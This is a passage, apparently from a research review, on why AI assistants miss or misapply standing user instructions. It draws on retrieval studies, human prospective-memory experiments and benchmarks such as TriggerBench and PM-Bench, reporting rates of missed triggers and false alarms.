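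Recent embedding models still have this weakness. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited documents to support the opposite of a claim they had originally supported. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, two embedding models scored the original higher in 58% and 56% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. Keyword search did so in 84%. The queries were general topics that didn't specify which version was right, so the test measures whether the reversal affects a retriever's scores.

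A search that misses the word "never" does little harm when memory holds only one rule about a subject, because a request that mentions peanuts will still retrieve "never suggest peanuts". But if memory also contains "loves peanut butter", saved before the user developed a peanut allergy, the search has no reliable way to prefer the current rule and may return only the old preference.

Retrievers also often fail when the query itself states an exclusion. *ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,452 queries of this kind, such as one for science fiction films from 2019 other than *Avengers: Endgame*. Nearly all the retrievers tested ranked the wanted document above the excluded one less than 60% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. An assistant that has read the peanut rule and then searches the web for "Thai recipes without peanuts" faces the same problem, because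 the word "peanuts" matches recipes that contain them.

Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, found that four embedding models put the excluded document among the top five results for 73% to 89% of these queries. Their remedy has a language model extract the excluded thing as a short query of its own, *q*ₑ, and subtracts similarity to it from the score of each document *d*:

score(*d*) = sim(*d*, *q*) − β · sim(*d*, *q*ₑ)

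With β at 0.3, the excluded document appeared in the top five for only 39% to 54% of queries, and the wanted one appeared there almost as often as before. A much larger β removed nearly all the excluded documents but also more of the wanted ones, including some that mentioned the excluded thing only in passing.

This method suits a search for recipes, but in a search of the memory store it would rank "never suggest peanuts" lower along with everything else about peanuts. The assistant would then miss the rule just when the user had repeated it.

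### When the prompt contradicts the training data

A model may receive a rule and still follow what it learned in training. Most pad thai recipes include peanuts, so a model has seen that combination many times and the user's rule against peanuts only once. Researchers have studied a related problem, called knowledge conflict, by giving models text that contradicts a fact from their training data.

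Studies differ on how often models follow the text they are given. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models ignored it about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed it in about 96% of cases. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to the quality of the texts. Longpre's team swapped names in existing passages, which left inconsistent details, while Xie's team used fluent passages written for the experiment.

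Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film, and placed a false statement before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false statement 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. When the models answered first and then received the statement as a new source, the rates fell to 85% and 84%. All five models followed false statements less often when they contradicted well-known facts than when they contradicted obscure ones.

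Current models therefore don't generally prefer their training to the text in the prompt, but the wording of the task has a large effect. When prompted to use their own knowledge, the models followed the false statement only 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Ignoring the statement was correct in that case, but it suggests a risk for standing instructions. A request for "the classic pad thai recipe" also calls for what the model already knows, so the model may give the peanut rule less weight.

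*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote lecture, reports that texts persuade models least about facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that these traits predicted resistance better than how well known the fact was. Neither result transfers directly to personal rules, because the experiments measure conflicts between facts. The training data contains no competing fact about what this user may eat, only a pattern of adding peanuts to certain dishes.

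### A correct answer and a rule obeyed

Most of these studies score whether an answer is true, but a standing instruction specifies what the assistant should do and is neither true nor false. When a document contradicts what a model has learned, the model may be right to doubt the document. It has no such reason to doubt "never suggest peanuts", because the user has the authority to decide that. The assistant needs to establish whether the user gave the instruction, whether it still holds and whether it covers the present request.

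*LongMemEval* comes closer than most studies to testing whether an assistant follows standing instructions. One of its seven question types checks whether the assistant uses a preference, for instance by suggesting accessories that fit the user's Sony camera when the user asks for photography equipment. But the assistant passes by including something suitable, whereas obeying a prohibition requires keeping the forbidden thing out of the whole answer, even in minor details.

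A failed search also affects facts and instructions differently. If the search fails to find the length of a user's commute, the model can detect that the answer is missing and report this. In *CUE-Mem*, memory systems that had missed indirect cues often declined to answer. If the search misses the peanut rule, the model can still write a good recipe, and nothing in the prompt indicates that a rule is absent.

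Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether an assistant will follow a standing instruction, for the same reason. The best system in the LoCoMo study answered 81% of questions correctly, which would make it useful for looking up old conversations. But a user with a peanut allergy needs the assistant to follow a rule about peanuts at every meal, and its failures may well come when the request looks least like the rule.

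## How people remember to carry out an intention later

Psychologists distinguish recalling an intention from remembering to act on it, much as Feng and colleagues separate recall tests from behaviour tests. Prospective memory is the ability to act on an intention at the right later moment, such as posting a letter on the way to work or giving a friend a message. Retrospective memory is the recall of facts and past events. Prospective memory is difficult because nobody tells the person to search their memory, as McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues (2015) explain in *Dual pathways to prospective remembering*. In a recall test the experimenter asks for the answer, but the friend doesn't ask for the message, so the person has to think of it while the two of them are talking about something else.

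### Pressing a key when a word appears

*Normal Aging and Prospective Memory* (Einstein and McDaniel, 1990) introduced the laboratory task on which most later experiments build. Before showing participants lists of words to recall, the experimenters told them to press a key whenever a certain word appeared in a list. Psychologists call the list-learning, which keeps participants busy, the ongoing task. The word that should trigger the intention is called the cue, and experimenters count how often people respond to it.

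Einstein and McDaniel gave this task to younger and older adults, along with three tests of retrospective memory. They expected the older group to do much worse at pressing the key, because people have to prompt themselves to do it. The older adults did worse on the retrospective tests, but they remembered to press the key as often as the younger adults. Scores on the retrospective tests were also not reliably related to how often people pressed the key. Two experiments are weak evidence that no relation exists, but they show that scoring well on a recall test does not guarantee that someone will act on time.

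An event-based intention, such as pressing a key when a certain word appears, is one where something in the surroundings marks the moment to act. A time-based intention, such as taking a cake out of the oven in forty minutes, has no such event unless the person sets an alarm. *Looking for cues over time* (Laera, Del Missier and colleagues, 2025) studied how people check for the right moment in both cases. In *Aging and Prospective Memory* (1995), Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues asked people to do something every ten minutes in one experiment and whenever a particular word appeared in another. Older adults did worse than younger adults on the time-based task but not on the event-based one. Most standing instructions are event-based, though "send me a summary every Friday" is time-based.

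Even with an event-based intention, a person has to notice that the moment has come and recall what they meant to do. Alnajashi (2026), in *Differential contributions of working memory and inhibitory control to prospective memory*, tried to separate the two. 84 adults saw pairs of words and judged which word had more letters. In one block, they had to press a different key whenever both words began with the same letter, so the cue was hard to notice but the response was easy. In another block, the cue was an obvious change of font, but people then had to count the letters in both words and choose a key based on whether the total was above eight.

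People who were better at repeating digits backwards, a test of working memory, responded correctly more often in the first block, but working memory made no significant difference in the second. Noticing and recalling therefore seem to draw on partly different abilities. However, the blocks always came in the same order, and neither isolates one ability completely.

Laboratory tasks like these are far from daily life, where people have several errands in mind at once. In 2000, Rendell and Craik developed a board game called Virtual Week to resemble daily life more closely. Players move through the days of an imaginary week, choose among everyday activities and have to remember errands, such as taking medicine at breakfast. Psychologists have used it to study ageing and clinical impairment, and Liu and Gabriel (2026) adapted it for AI agents in *PM-Bench*.

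### Attention or association

Psychologists disagree about how an intention comes to mind when nobody asks for it. Smith (2003), in *The Cost of Remembering to Remember in Event-Based Prospective Memory*, argued that bringing it to mind can require attention even before the cue appears. In her lexical decision task, participants decided as fast as they could whether each string of letters was a word. Some also had to press a special key if any of six target words appeared.

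The people with this extra intention were slower to decide, even on trials without a target word. The slower people in this group remembered to press the key more often. When Smith gave people an extra task that tested retrospective memory instead, slower decisions did not go with better memory. She argues that people use some of their attention to stay prepared for the cue, which psychologists call monitoring, and that this leaves less attention for the ongoing task.

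McDaniel and Einstein (2000), in *Strategic and Automatic Processes in Prospective Memory Retrieval*, proposed that people can either monitor for the cue or rely on it to bring the intention to mind without any effort beforehand. Someone who intends to press a key at the word "rake" forms an association between the word and the action. When they read "rake" and take in its meaning, the association may bring the action to mind, and it feels as if the thought just popped up. Psychologists call this spontaneous retrieval, where "retrieval" means coming to mind, not searching a memory store. McDaniel and Einstein's account, the multiprocess framework, predicts that the cue, the ongoing task and the person affect which way people rely on and how well it works.

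### Focal and non-focal cues

According to the multiprocess framework, a cue works best without monitoring if the ongoing task makes people process the same features that they had in mind when they formed the intention. Such a cue is focal. If the ongoing task directs attention to other features, the cue is non-focal. McDaniel and colleagues illustrate the difference with the lexical decision task:

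| Intention | What the ongoing task makes people process | Kind of cue |
|---|---|---|
| Press the key at the word "rake" | Whether the letters form a meaningful word | Focal |
| Press the key at any word beginning with *r* | Whether the letters form a meaningful word | Non-focal |

In both cases, people can see "rake" on the screen and correctly judge it to be a word. With the second intention, they can easily miss that it is a cue, because the task doesn't make them consider first letters. Whether a cue is focal therefore depends on how it fits the task. If the task were to put words into alphabetical order, "any word beginning with *r*" would become a focal cue.

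In one experiment that McDaniel and colleagues describe, participants did more than 500 lexical decisions before the only target appeared. By then, people with the focal cue had stopped monitoring for it, and people with the non-focal cue were doing little monitoring. Most people still responded to the focal cue, but very few responded to the non-focal one. Responding to the non-focal cue depended on whether the person happened to be monitoring shortly before it appeared.

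Ageing also seems to affect the two routes differently. McDaniel and colleagues cite a study in which older adults did as well as younger ones with a focal cue but worse with a non-focal cue. This fits the idea that monitoring gets harder with age while spontaneous retrieval does not, and may help explain why the 1990 experiments found no decline.

### The dispute about slower responses

*Multiple processes in prospective memory retrieval* (Einstein et al., 2005) reports five experiments designed to decide between the theories. The first four measured whether having an intention slowed people down on the ongoing task, and the fifth tested directly for spontaneous retrieval. The researchers concluded that spontaneous retrieval exists and can support good prospective memory, and that how much people monitor depends on the task and the person.

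One way to test for spontaneous retrieval is to suspend the intention. In one such experiment, participants are told to press a key when they see the word "writer", but only in a later task. Before that task, they make lexical decisions and have no reason to monitor for the word. When "writer" appears unexpectedly, they respond to it more slowly than to similar words, which suggests that it has reminded them of something.

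Because a slow response doesn't show what came to mind, Einstein, McDaniel and others interrupted people during the suspended phase and asked what they were thinking about. None of the 82 participants mentioned the intention before the first target word, but about 40% did just after it. Nobody seemed to be thinking about it beforehand, which is strong evidence against the view that people must always monitor. The results also show that spontaneous retrieval often fails, though people might have thought of the intention more often if it had been in force.

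Smith, Hunt, McVay and McConnell (2007) also found evidence for the attention theory. People in their study were slower overall even when they had only one, very noticeable cue to remember, and the researchers concluded that spontaneous retrieval does not occur. Einstein and McDaniel (2010) replied in *Prospective memory and what costs do not reveal about retrieval processes* that overall slowing can't settle the matter, because people may monitor when the experiment makes the intention seem important, even if they could have remembered without monitoring.

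The slowing may not be a sign of monitoring. Heathcote, Loft and Remington (2015) analysed response times with a mathematical model in which evidence for an answer builds up until it reaches a threshold. Anderson, Rummel and McDaniel report in *Proceeding with care for successful prospective memory* that, in this analysis, people with an intention raised their threshold. According to delay theory, they wait a little longer before answering, which gives the intention time to come to mind before they have finished with the word. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Costs in Prospective Memory*, Anderson, Strube and McDaniel (2019) did a meta-analysis of the experiments on slowing and interpreted the results in terms of both monitoring and delay theory.

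If delay is what matters, forcing people to wait should help them notice non-focal cues. Some research found that it did, and a pause of only 600 milliseconds removed the advantage of focal cues. *Wait a Second... Boundary Conditions on Delayed Responding Theories* (Ball, Vogel and colleagues, 2020) then examined how generally this holds.

More recent work treats the two routes as interacting, rather than asking which one people use. *The Dynamic Interplay Between Bottom-Up and Top-Down Processes Supporting Prospective Remembering*, a review, describes how monitoring and spontaneous retrieval influence each other. For example, coming across one cue can prompt a person to start watching for the next.

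People also choose when to monitor. In *Is Prospective Memory Monitoring Governed by Dual Processes*, Valdez and Bugg (2026) give the example of someone with a message for a friend who is often on campus and rarely at the gym. That person can watch for the friend on campus and relax elsewhere. They tested Guynn's 2003 theory, which divides monitoring into a general readiness that lasts as long as the person is on campus and a check of each passer-by who might be the friend. Their first experiment supported the theory, but a second one with the lexical decision task gave it little support. They also report that theorists generally agree that monitoring takes effort.

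Spontaneous retrieval also takes some effort. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* (2025) describes experiments by Harrison and colleagues in which a moderately demanding second task left spontaneous retrieval intact, but generating random numbers at the same time impaired it. The evidence as a whole favours the multiprocess view for focal cues. For non-focal cues, the two theories make much the same prediction, that people who aren't watching for the cue will usually miss it.

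### Plans, cues and reminders

People can improve their chances when they form the intention. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studied plans of the form "If X happens, I will do Y", which he called implementation intentions. "I will take my tablets" states only a goal, whereas "If I sit down to breakfast, I will take my tablets" also specifies the moment. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect of *d* = 0.65. The measure *d* is the difference between the average results of two groups, divided by the standard deviation:

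*d* = (mean with plan − mean without plan) / standard deviation

If results follow a normal distribution, a value of 0.65 means the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one. The tests covered many kinds of goals, and people miss goals for reasons other than forgetting, such as a lack of willpower, so the figure doesn't measure prospective memory alone. McDaniel and Scullin (2010) concluded that an if-then plan does not make the response to a cue automatic.

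A distinctive cue helps people remember to carry out an intention. Einstein and McDaniel found in 1990 that people remembered better when the cue was an unfamiliar word, and also when they could use an external aid. Stressing the importance of the intention improves performance with non-focal cues, which the ongoing task does not itself draw attention to, but people then do that task more slowly.

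Reminders can help without slowing the ongoing task if they contain the right information. Peper and colleagues (2022) tested them in *Benefits From Prospective Memory Offloading Depend on Memory Load and Reminder Type*. In their first three experiments, reminders helped more when people had a lot to remember. The fourth compared reminders that showed the target, the action or both. Performance improved only when reminders showed both, and these reminders didn't slow the ongoing task. By this result, a note reading "Peanuts!" or "Leave them out!" would be much less useful than one that connects the two.

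A simple reminder may be enough when the person knows what it stands for. In an experiment described by Finstad (2006), a small blue dot in the corner of a computer screen reminded people of their intention and overcame the harmful effect of interruptions. The dot did not specify the target or the action, but it was probably enough because it stayed in view and stood for one known intention. A person with many intentions would not know which one the dot referred to.

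### Carrying out an intention that is over

People also have to stop acting on an intention once it no longer applies. Someone who takes their medicine at breakfast and again at dinner because the bottle is on the table has made what psychologists call a commission error. Scullin, Bugg and McDaniel (2012) studied such errors in *Whoops, I Did It Again*.

Experimenters told 73 younger and 72 older adults to press the Q key whenever they saw either of two words, such as "corn" and "dancer". After the participants had done this for a while, the experimenters told them the task was finished and they no longer needed to press Q. Each of the two words then appeared five more times during a long series of lexical decisions, in which participants only had to judge whether each item was a word.

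Altogether, 26% of the older adults and 10% of the younger ones pressed Q at least once. The errors depended heavily on the conditions. For some participants, the target words always appeared against a coloured background, which made them stand out. Some had done lexical decisions from the start, while others had first rated how easily words brought an image to mind. The table shows how often people pressed Q when a target word reappeared:

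| Background of target words | Ongoing task before and after | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Same | 2% | 8% |
| Coloured | Different | 0% | 6% |
| Coloured | Same | 18% | 44% |

The noticeable cue that would have helped people remember an active intention made it harder for them to drop a finished one, at least while they were still doing the same task. An earlier study by the same researchers used ordinary backgrounds and a change of task. It found no errors, although older adults still slowed down at the old target words.

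Scullin and colleagues suggest that the cue still brings the old intention to mind, and that people make the error when they fail to suppress it. Older adults who made errors also did worse on tests of suppressing a response. One older participant called the key press "a conditioned response" and reported having said "whoops" during the task. Another participant, who made no errors, had to hold back when the words appeared. Alternatively, people may remember the original instruction sooner than they remember that it has ended. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the results, because the differences remained when Scullin and colleagues left out everyone who might have been confused, and people who made errors had spent about as long reading the message that the task was finished as those who didn't.

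People sometimes act on an intention that was called off before they had ever carried it out, so habit can't be the whole explanation. *The role of cue salience in prospective memory commission errors* (2024) examines these errors and sets out how the two main theories would explain them. If remembering depends on monitoring for the cue, the person has failed to stop monitoring. The other theory is that the cue brings the action to mind without monitoring, and it would still do so after the intention is cancelled because the association between them remains.

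### Predictions for an assistant

A designer could draw several predictions about assistants from these experiments, though only tests on models can show whether they hold. The most important, based on the difference between focal and non-focal cues, is that an assistant should miss a standing instruction more often when the later request doesn't resemble it, which is also where similarity search is weak. For example, an assistant should be most likely to miss "Never suggest peanuts" when food is only a detail of the request, as in planning a birthday party.

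The same reasoning suggests that the assistant will overlook the menu rule more often when it is busy with other work, such as a budget for the party, than when the user has asked only for a menu. Longer lists of instructions should also cause more failures, and reminders should help most with long lists.

The results on plans and reminders predict that an instruction will work better if it includes both the situation and the action, as in "If a dish may contain peanuts, leave them out or suggest another dish". A general reminder to follow the user's preferences should help less when the user has many preferences. If greater vigilance has drawbacks for models as it does for people, stressing a rule's importance may make them slower or worse at the rest of the task, or lead them to apply the rule where it doesn't belong.

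People sometimes make commission errors, which means they carry out an intention after it no longer applies. These errors suggest that telling an assistant a rule has ended may not be enough to stop it from following the rule. If a user rules out peanuts while their brother is staying, the assistant may keep leaving them out after he has gone home and the user has lifted the rule, because a search of its memory can return the old entry without the update. Unlike people, software can delete the old instruction outright, but it has to find every copy, including any in a summary.

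## Tests of whether language models act at the right moment

In 2026, several research groups adapted prospective memory experiments to test whether language models act on something from earlier in a conversation without being asked. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this ability with answering questions about the same conversations, using 1,265 tasks from daily life and programming and 440 matching recall questions.

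### A cello in the boot of a taxi

Each task begins with a constraint, a fact or rule that the user mentions in passing and that will matter later. In one task, the user is taking a taxi to a cello lesson and puts the cello in the boot because it doesn't fit on the back seat. The conversation then turns to other things. At the trigger, the user has arrived and is about to get out, and a good assistant would remind them about the cello. (The cellist Yo-Yo Ma really did leave his instrument in the boot of a taxi, in 1999.)

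Zhang and colleagues wrote several versions of most tasks:

| Version | What happens | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The user arrives and gets ready to leave the taxi. | Remind them about the cello. |
| Overloaded | The user also asks whether to buy their teacher flowers from a nearby florist. | Answer the question and remind them about the cello. |
| Negative | The driver has already reminded the user about the cello. | Give no reminder. |
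| Recall question | The user asks where the cello is. | Say that it is in the boot. |

A task was kept only if a model could solve it when shown just the constraint and the trigger, and was dropped if a model could guess the warning from the trigger alone. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with each of two human annotators on at least 93% of a sample of 104.

The models' system prompt told them to watch for forgotten objects, approaching appointments, broken rules and unfinished tasks, and to mention them when the situation called for it. In the main test, they also had the whole conversation in their context window, so when they failed, they had both the relevant fact and a general instruction to speak up.

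### Recall holds up while action declines

GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the recall questions correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. When it had to give the warning without being asked, it succeeded over 90% of the time with only the constraint and trigger in the prompt, but under 40% of the time at 100,000 tokens. A version of the open model Qwen3 that reasons before answering fell from 96% to 44%.

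Much of GPT-4o's decline seems to happen early in a conversation. In the main test, where conversations average 2,500 tokens, it gave the warning in only 63% of clean cases. That figure includes programming tasks, which the length test leaves out, so the two tests are only roughly comparable. But the result is consistent with the earlier finding that models often ignored a user's preference after about 3,000 tokens of unrelated conversation.

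### Warnings that nobody needs

An assistant could pass every clean task by constantly reminding the user of everything, so the negative versions measure false alarms, where the assistant applies or mentions something when it shouldn't.

| Model | Warns, clean trigger | Warns, overloaded trigger | Stays silent when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
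| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 92.8% | 64.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 caught nearly every clean trigger but gave an unnecessary warning in more than half of the negative cases. Some false alarms are harmless, such as a second reminder about a cello, but others are more annoying. In one task, the user has set a 50-dollar limit for a takeaway and orders a 25-dollar meal, so an assistant that objects has misapplied the rule.

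The benchmark's overall score penalises false alarms only lightly, because 976 of the 1,265 tasks call for a warning. An assistant that gave the specified warning every time would score 77%, compared with GPT-4.1's 60%. Most moments in a real conversation call for no reminder, so false alarms would be a larger problem in daily use.

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce both missed triggers and false alarms by changing the system prompt, which they tested on a sample of 260 tasks. When they told GPT-4o to remind the user at the slightest hint of relevance, it caught 88% of clean triggers instead of 60%, but stayed silent in only 53% of negative cases instead of 88%. When they told GPT-5.2 that false alarms carried a heavy penalty, it stayed silent in 55% of negative cases instead of 42%, but its success on overloaded triggers fell from 92% to 57%.

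More reasoning worked better than a sterner prompt. GPT-5.2 improved by 27 points on overloaded triggers when its reasoning was raised from none to high, with about as many false alarms. A model can therefore get better at recognising the right moment without responding more often at the wrong ones.

### Asking for the warning

The user in these tasks never asks for a reminder, which makes them harder than most standing instructions. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on versions in which the user adds a request, such as asking for a heads-up if they seem to have forgotten. The request doesn't mention when or how the problem will arise. These are the results for state-tracking tasks, in which the model has to keep track of the condition or location of something, like the cello:

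| Conversation and trigger | Fact mentioned in passing | User also asks for a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Short, clean | 57.4% | 100% |
| Short, overloaded | 25.0% | 60.2% |
| 40,000 tokens, clean | 31.5% | 80.6% |
| 40,000 tokens, overloaded | 13.0% | 40.7% |

The request made a large difference in every row, which is encouraging for users who state their rules outright. But GPT-4.1 still missed most of the explicitly requested warnings when the conversation was long and the user asked for something else at the critical moment. It also gave somewhat more false alarms on these tasks, staying silent in 73% of negative cases instead of 82%.

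### Triggers that repeat the words of the rule

Length hardly reduced performance on one group of tasks, in which the user states a rule or condition and later does something it covers. For example, the user says they must not place any takeaway order over 50 dollars, and later asks for help ordering a sushi platter for 85. GPT-4o still caught about 90% of these cases at 100,000 tokens, while its results on the other everyday tasks collapsed.

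Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shared words. After they removed frequent words, only 5% of these rules shared no word with their trigger, compared with at least 94% of tasks about objects, appointments and interrupted work. "Order" and "dollars" in the later request are cues to the rule, much as the wording of a recall question is a cue to its answer, whereas "We're here, I'm getting out" contains no cue to a cello.

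The tasks differ in other ways too, so shared words may not be the whole explanation. The spending limit is phrased as a rule, and an order for 85 dollars openly breaks it, whereas the memory about the cello only records an event. To isolate the effect of shared words, researchers would have to keep the rule and trigger the same and vary only their wording. For "never suggest peanuts", the results imply that an assistant is much more likely to follow the rule when asked for peanut sauce than when asked for pad thai.

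Triggers in ordinary conversation may share more words with their constraints than triggers in TriggerBench do. Groff (2026), in *Memory That Looks Forward*, had a language model write 48 dialogues with the same pattern, without checking as they were written how hard they were for similarity search. The search ranked the constraint in the bottom half of the dialogue's turns in 17% of the first batch and 29% of the second. Groff concludes that resemblance is usually enough to find the constraint.

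That conclusion looks optimistic. Even in the easier dialogues, the search ranked the constraint in the top five results only 55% of the time. It did so in 41 of all 96 tasks that called for action, so an assistant that retrieves five items would have missed the constraint in more than half of them. The study is small and uses a small embedding model, so the exact figures may not carry over to a commercial product.

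### Keeping the constraint in view

Zhang and colleagues also tested memory software, with GPT-4.1 writing all the answers. Basic retrieval by similarity scored 51.6% overall and Mem0 scored 53.2%, both worse than giving GPT-4.1 the full conversation (60.0%). Only a simplified copy of Letta did better than the full conversation, scoring 62.3%. It has a searchable archive and a block of up to 2,000 characters that the model always sees. After each turn, a language model decides whether to add something to this block.

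In one conversation about photography, the user mentions that they and their partner drink an anniversary toast at exactly 4:45 every year. Later, at 4:35, the user says they have been reorganising camera files and asks for the time. Basic retrieval returned six turns about photography, but not the one that mentioned the toast. The Letta copy had recorded the toast in the visible block, so the model told the user the time and added that they had ten minutes left before the toast.

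For tasks about time, basic retrieval found the constraint in 57% of clean cases but only 15% of overloaded ones, because the extra request changes the search query. The Letta copy had the constraint available in 95% of clean cases and 90% of overloaded ones. Its memory block is already in place before the trigger arrives, so a confusing request can't remove it.

But the language model has to recognise in advance what will matter. In the clean tasks, it put 93% of the time commitments into the visible block, but only 33% of the facts about objects and other temporary states. An explicit instruction like "never suggest peanuts" should be easier to recognise as worth keeping than a fact like "The cello is in the boot". Constant visibility also has a drawback, because the Letta copy gave more false alarms than GPT-4.1 with the full conversation, staying silent in 55% of negative cases instead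 of 77%.

### Formatting rules combined with other work

Rules such as "stop using em dashes" apply to every answer, so they need no trigger. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether models follow such rules while doing other tasks. Mittal took 90 writing requests, each with a formatting rule that software can check, and added trivia questions, multiple-choice questions, maths problems or a news article to summarise. The rule and the added tasks were in the same prompt.

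| Share of answers that follow the rule | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing request only | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| With one maths problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| With five maths problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| Five maths problems and a reminder, without the writing request | 92.6% | 100% | 98.1% |

Compliance fell in all 18 combinations of model and extra work. Mittal's abstract reports drops of 2 to 21 points, but the detailed results show drops of 1 to 20. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the answer. With one maths problem added, compliance with a rule to finish on an exact phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and 17 for the other two models. Compliance with rules against commas or particular words barely changed. Each type of rule had only six requests, so the pattern is more reliable than the individual figures.

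Mittal attributes the difference to timing. A model can apply "no commas" at every word, but it has to follow an instruction about the ending after writing hundreds of words on something else. The printed examples suggest that many of the failures occurred simply because the software checked the end of the whole answer. In one, the user asked for a rap about Alexander the Great that finished with "Peace!" and nothing after it, and then for a summary of a news article. The model ended the rap correctly and wrote the summary below it, so the software counted a violation.

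Many users would accept that answer. Mittal examined 187 cases in which a model solved the extra task but broke a rule it had followed without the extra work. Going by Mittal's descriptions of the types of failure, the model applied the rule to only part of the answer in up to 169 of them. Some of these are plain errors, such as avoiding commas in a sentence and then using them in the arithmetic. Others are disagreements about how far the rule extends, which also arise with standing instructions.

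It is also unclear how much the reminder helps. When Mittal put the rule under a heading that called it important and ended the prompt with a sentence telling the model to follow all formatting instructions, compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. But these prompts also left out the original writing request, so the model had less to do and its answers were much shorter. In a separate experiment with several rules at once, Mittal compared prompts with and without the closing reminder. The reminder raised average compliance by only 6 points for o4-mini and 2 to 3 points for the other two models, and it sometimes lowered compliance.

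Following a formatting rule also lowered the models' accuracy, by 3 to 11 points on single maths problems and by 6 to 10 points on multiple-choice questions. Mittal highlights a much larger fall for o4-mini, from 93% to 27%, but this compares one problem without a rule to three problems with a rule. On a single problem, the rule lowered o4-mini's accuracy from 93% to 86%. The model also did better on five problems (54%) than on three, so the number of problems can't explain the 27%.

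Adding more rules had a clearer effect. Without any maths, o4-mini followed a single rule every time, but followed all of five rules in only 55% of answers. With three maths problems added, that fell to 32.5%. DeepSeek followed all five rules in 65% of answers with or without the maths, and Llama fell from 95% to 75%. Part of the effect of adding rules arises because each one is another chance to make an error. If a model follows each rule with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it follows all *n* rules with probability *p*ⁿ. A model that follows each rule 89% of the time would therefore follow all five in only about 56% of answers.

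### A week of errands

In PM-Bench, an agent runs errands during a simulated 80-step week, which Liu and Gabriel based on the board game Virtual Week. At each step, the agent reads a short scene, chooses an everyday activity such as pouring coffee, and may pick errands from a menu that also contains irrelevant actions. Some errands are due at a set time and others after an event. The agent sometimes has to check a clock, an inbox or another source to find out that an errand is due. The user also cancels or changes some errands during the week.

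Liu and Gabriel score the agents with F1, which combines correct actions (*TP*), actions that weren't due (*FP*) and missed ones (*FN*):

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

Suppose ten errands are due. A cautious agent does five of them and nothing else, and scores 10/15, or 67%. An eager agent does all ten and another ten that weren't due, and scores 20/30, also 67%. A user would have very different experiences with the two agents, so the number of false alarms should be reported alongside the score.

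| Set-up | Average F1, eight models | False alarms, all eight models | Errands from an earlier day done on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60.0% | 199 | 44.6% |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 37.5% |
| Periodic prompts, if the agent wants them | 65.1% | 178 | 50.0% |
| Prompts every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 32.1% |
| Prompts every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 35.7% |
| Three specialist agents and a coordinator | 45.2% | 273 | 10.7% |

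In two further set-ups, the three specialists voted on what to do, and the average F1 was below 40%.

In their abstract, Liu and Gabriel attribute their best result, 65.1%, to an agent using GPT-5.4. Their tables show that this figure is the average of all eight models with optional prompts. GPT-5.4 alone scored 79.1% with those prompts, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.9% with no aid. The strongest models are therefore considerably better than the abstract implies, and they gained little from the aids.

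The periodic prompts suggested sources to check, without revealing whether anything was due. When the prompts came automatically every 30 minutes, the agents caught 60% of the errands that depended on the clock, up from 46%, but they also carried out more than twice as many errands that weren't due. Even with these prompts, the agents did only 16% of the errands that depended on another source on time. In one unaided run, GPT-5.4 missed an errand because it never checked whether a library book was ready.

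The to-do list reduced false alarms by a third, but the agents completed fewer errands from earlier days. The list's five-item limit may have pushed out errands that were still days away. The optional prompts' lead also depends on a single model. Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the Qwen models, rose from 42% to 72% with them. Without that model, the averages are 65.0% for the to-do list and 64.1% for optional prompts.

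Later systems do better by tracking whether an errand is still pending. The system in Zhao and Wu's *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) stores each errand as a trigger, an action and a status, and uses ordinary code for much of the bookkeeping. It raised DeepSeek-Chat's F1 from 67.7% to 82.9%. Zhao and Wu present this as an improvement on the earlier 65.1%, but GPT-5.4's 79.1% is the fairer comparison. Six kinds of memory software that retrieve past information lowered DeepSeek-Chat's score to between 46.5% and 58.3%.

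Retrieval can help. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 52% to 66%, though a system that tracks pending intentions reached 76%. Retrieval can find a relevant memory without establishing whether it is time to act on it. In one of the paper's examples, the agent was to call an insurance desk at a set time. Two memory systems retrieved the errand when related events came up earlier and proposed the call too soon, and one proposed it again after the user had cancelled it.

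### The comparison with human memory

The obvious objection to calling any of this prospective memory is that the model often hasn't forgotten anything in the human sense. In Mittal's prompts and TriggerBench's full conversations, the user's words stay in the context window and the model processes them again for every word it writes, whereas someone who leaves a cello in a taxi has no transcript of the journey to consult.

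The usual reply is that the comparison is only about behaviour. Mittal calls the failures a functional analogue of human ones and notes that the instruction remains visible throughout. Bei and colleagues say their system approximates what prospective memory does but does not model how human memory works. On this view, psychology helps researchers design tests and gives them predictions to check, but explaining the failures requires studying the models themselves.

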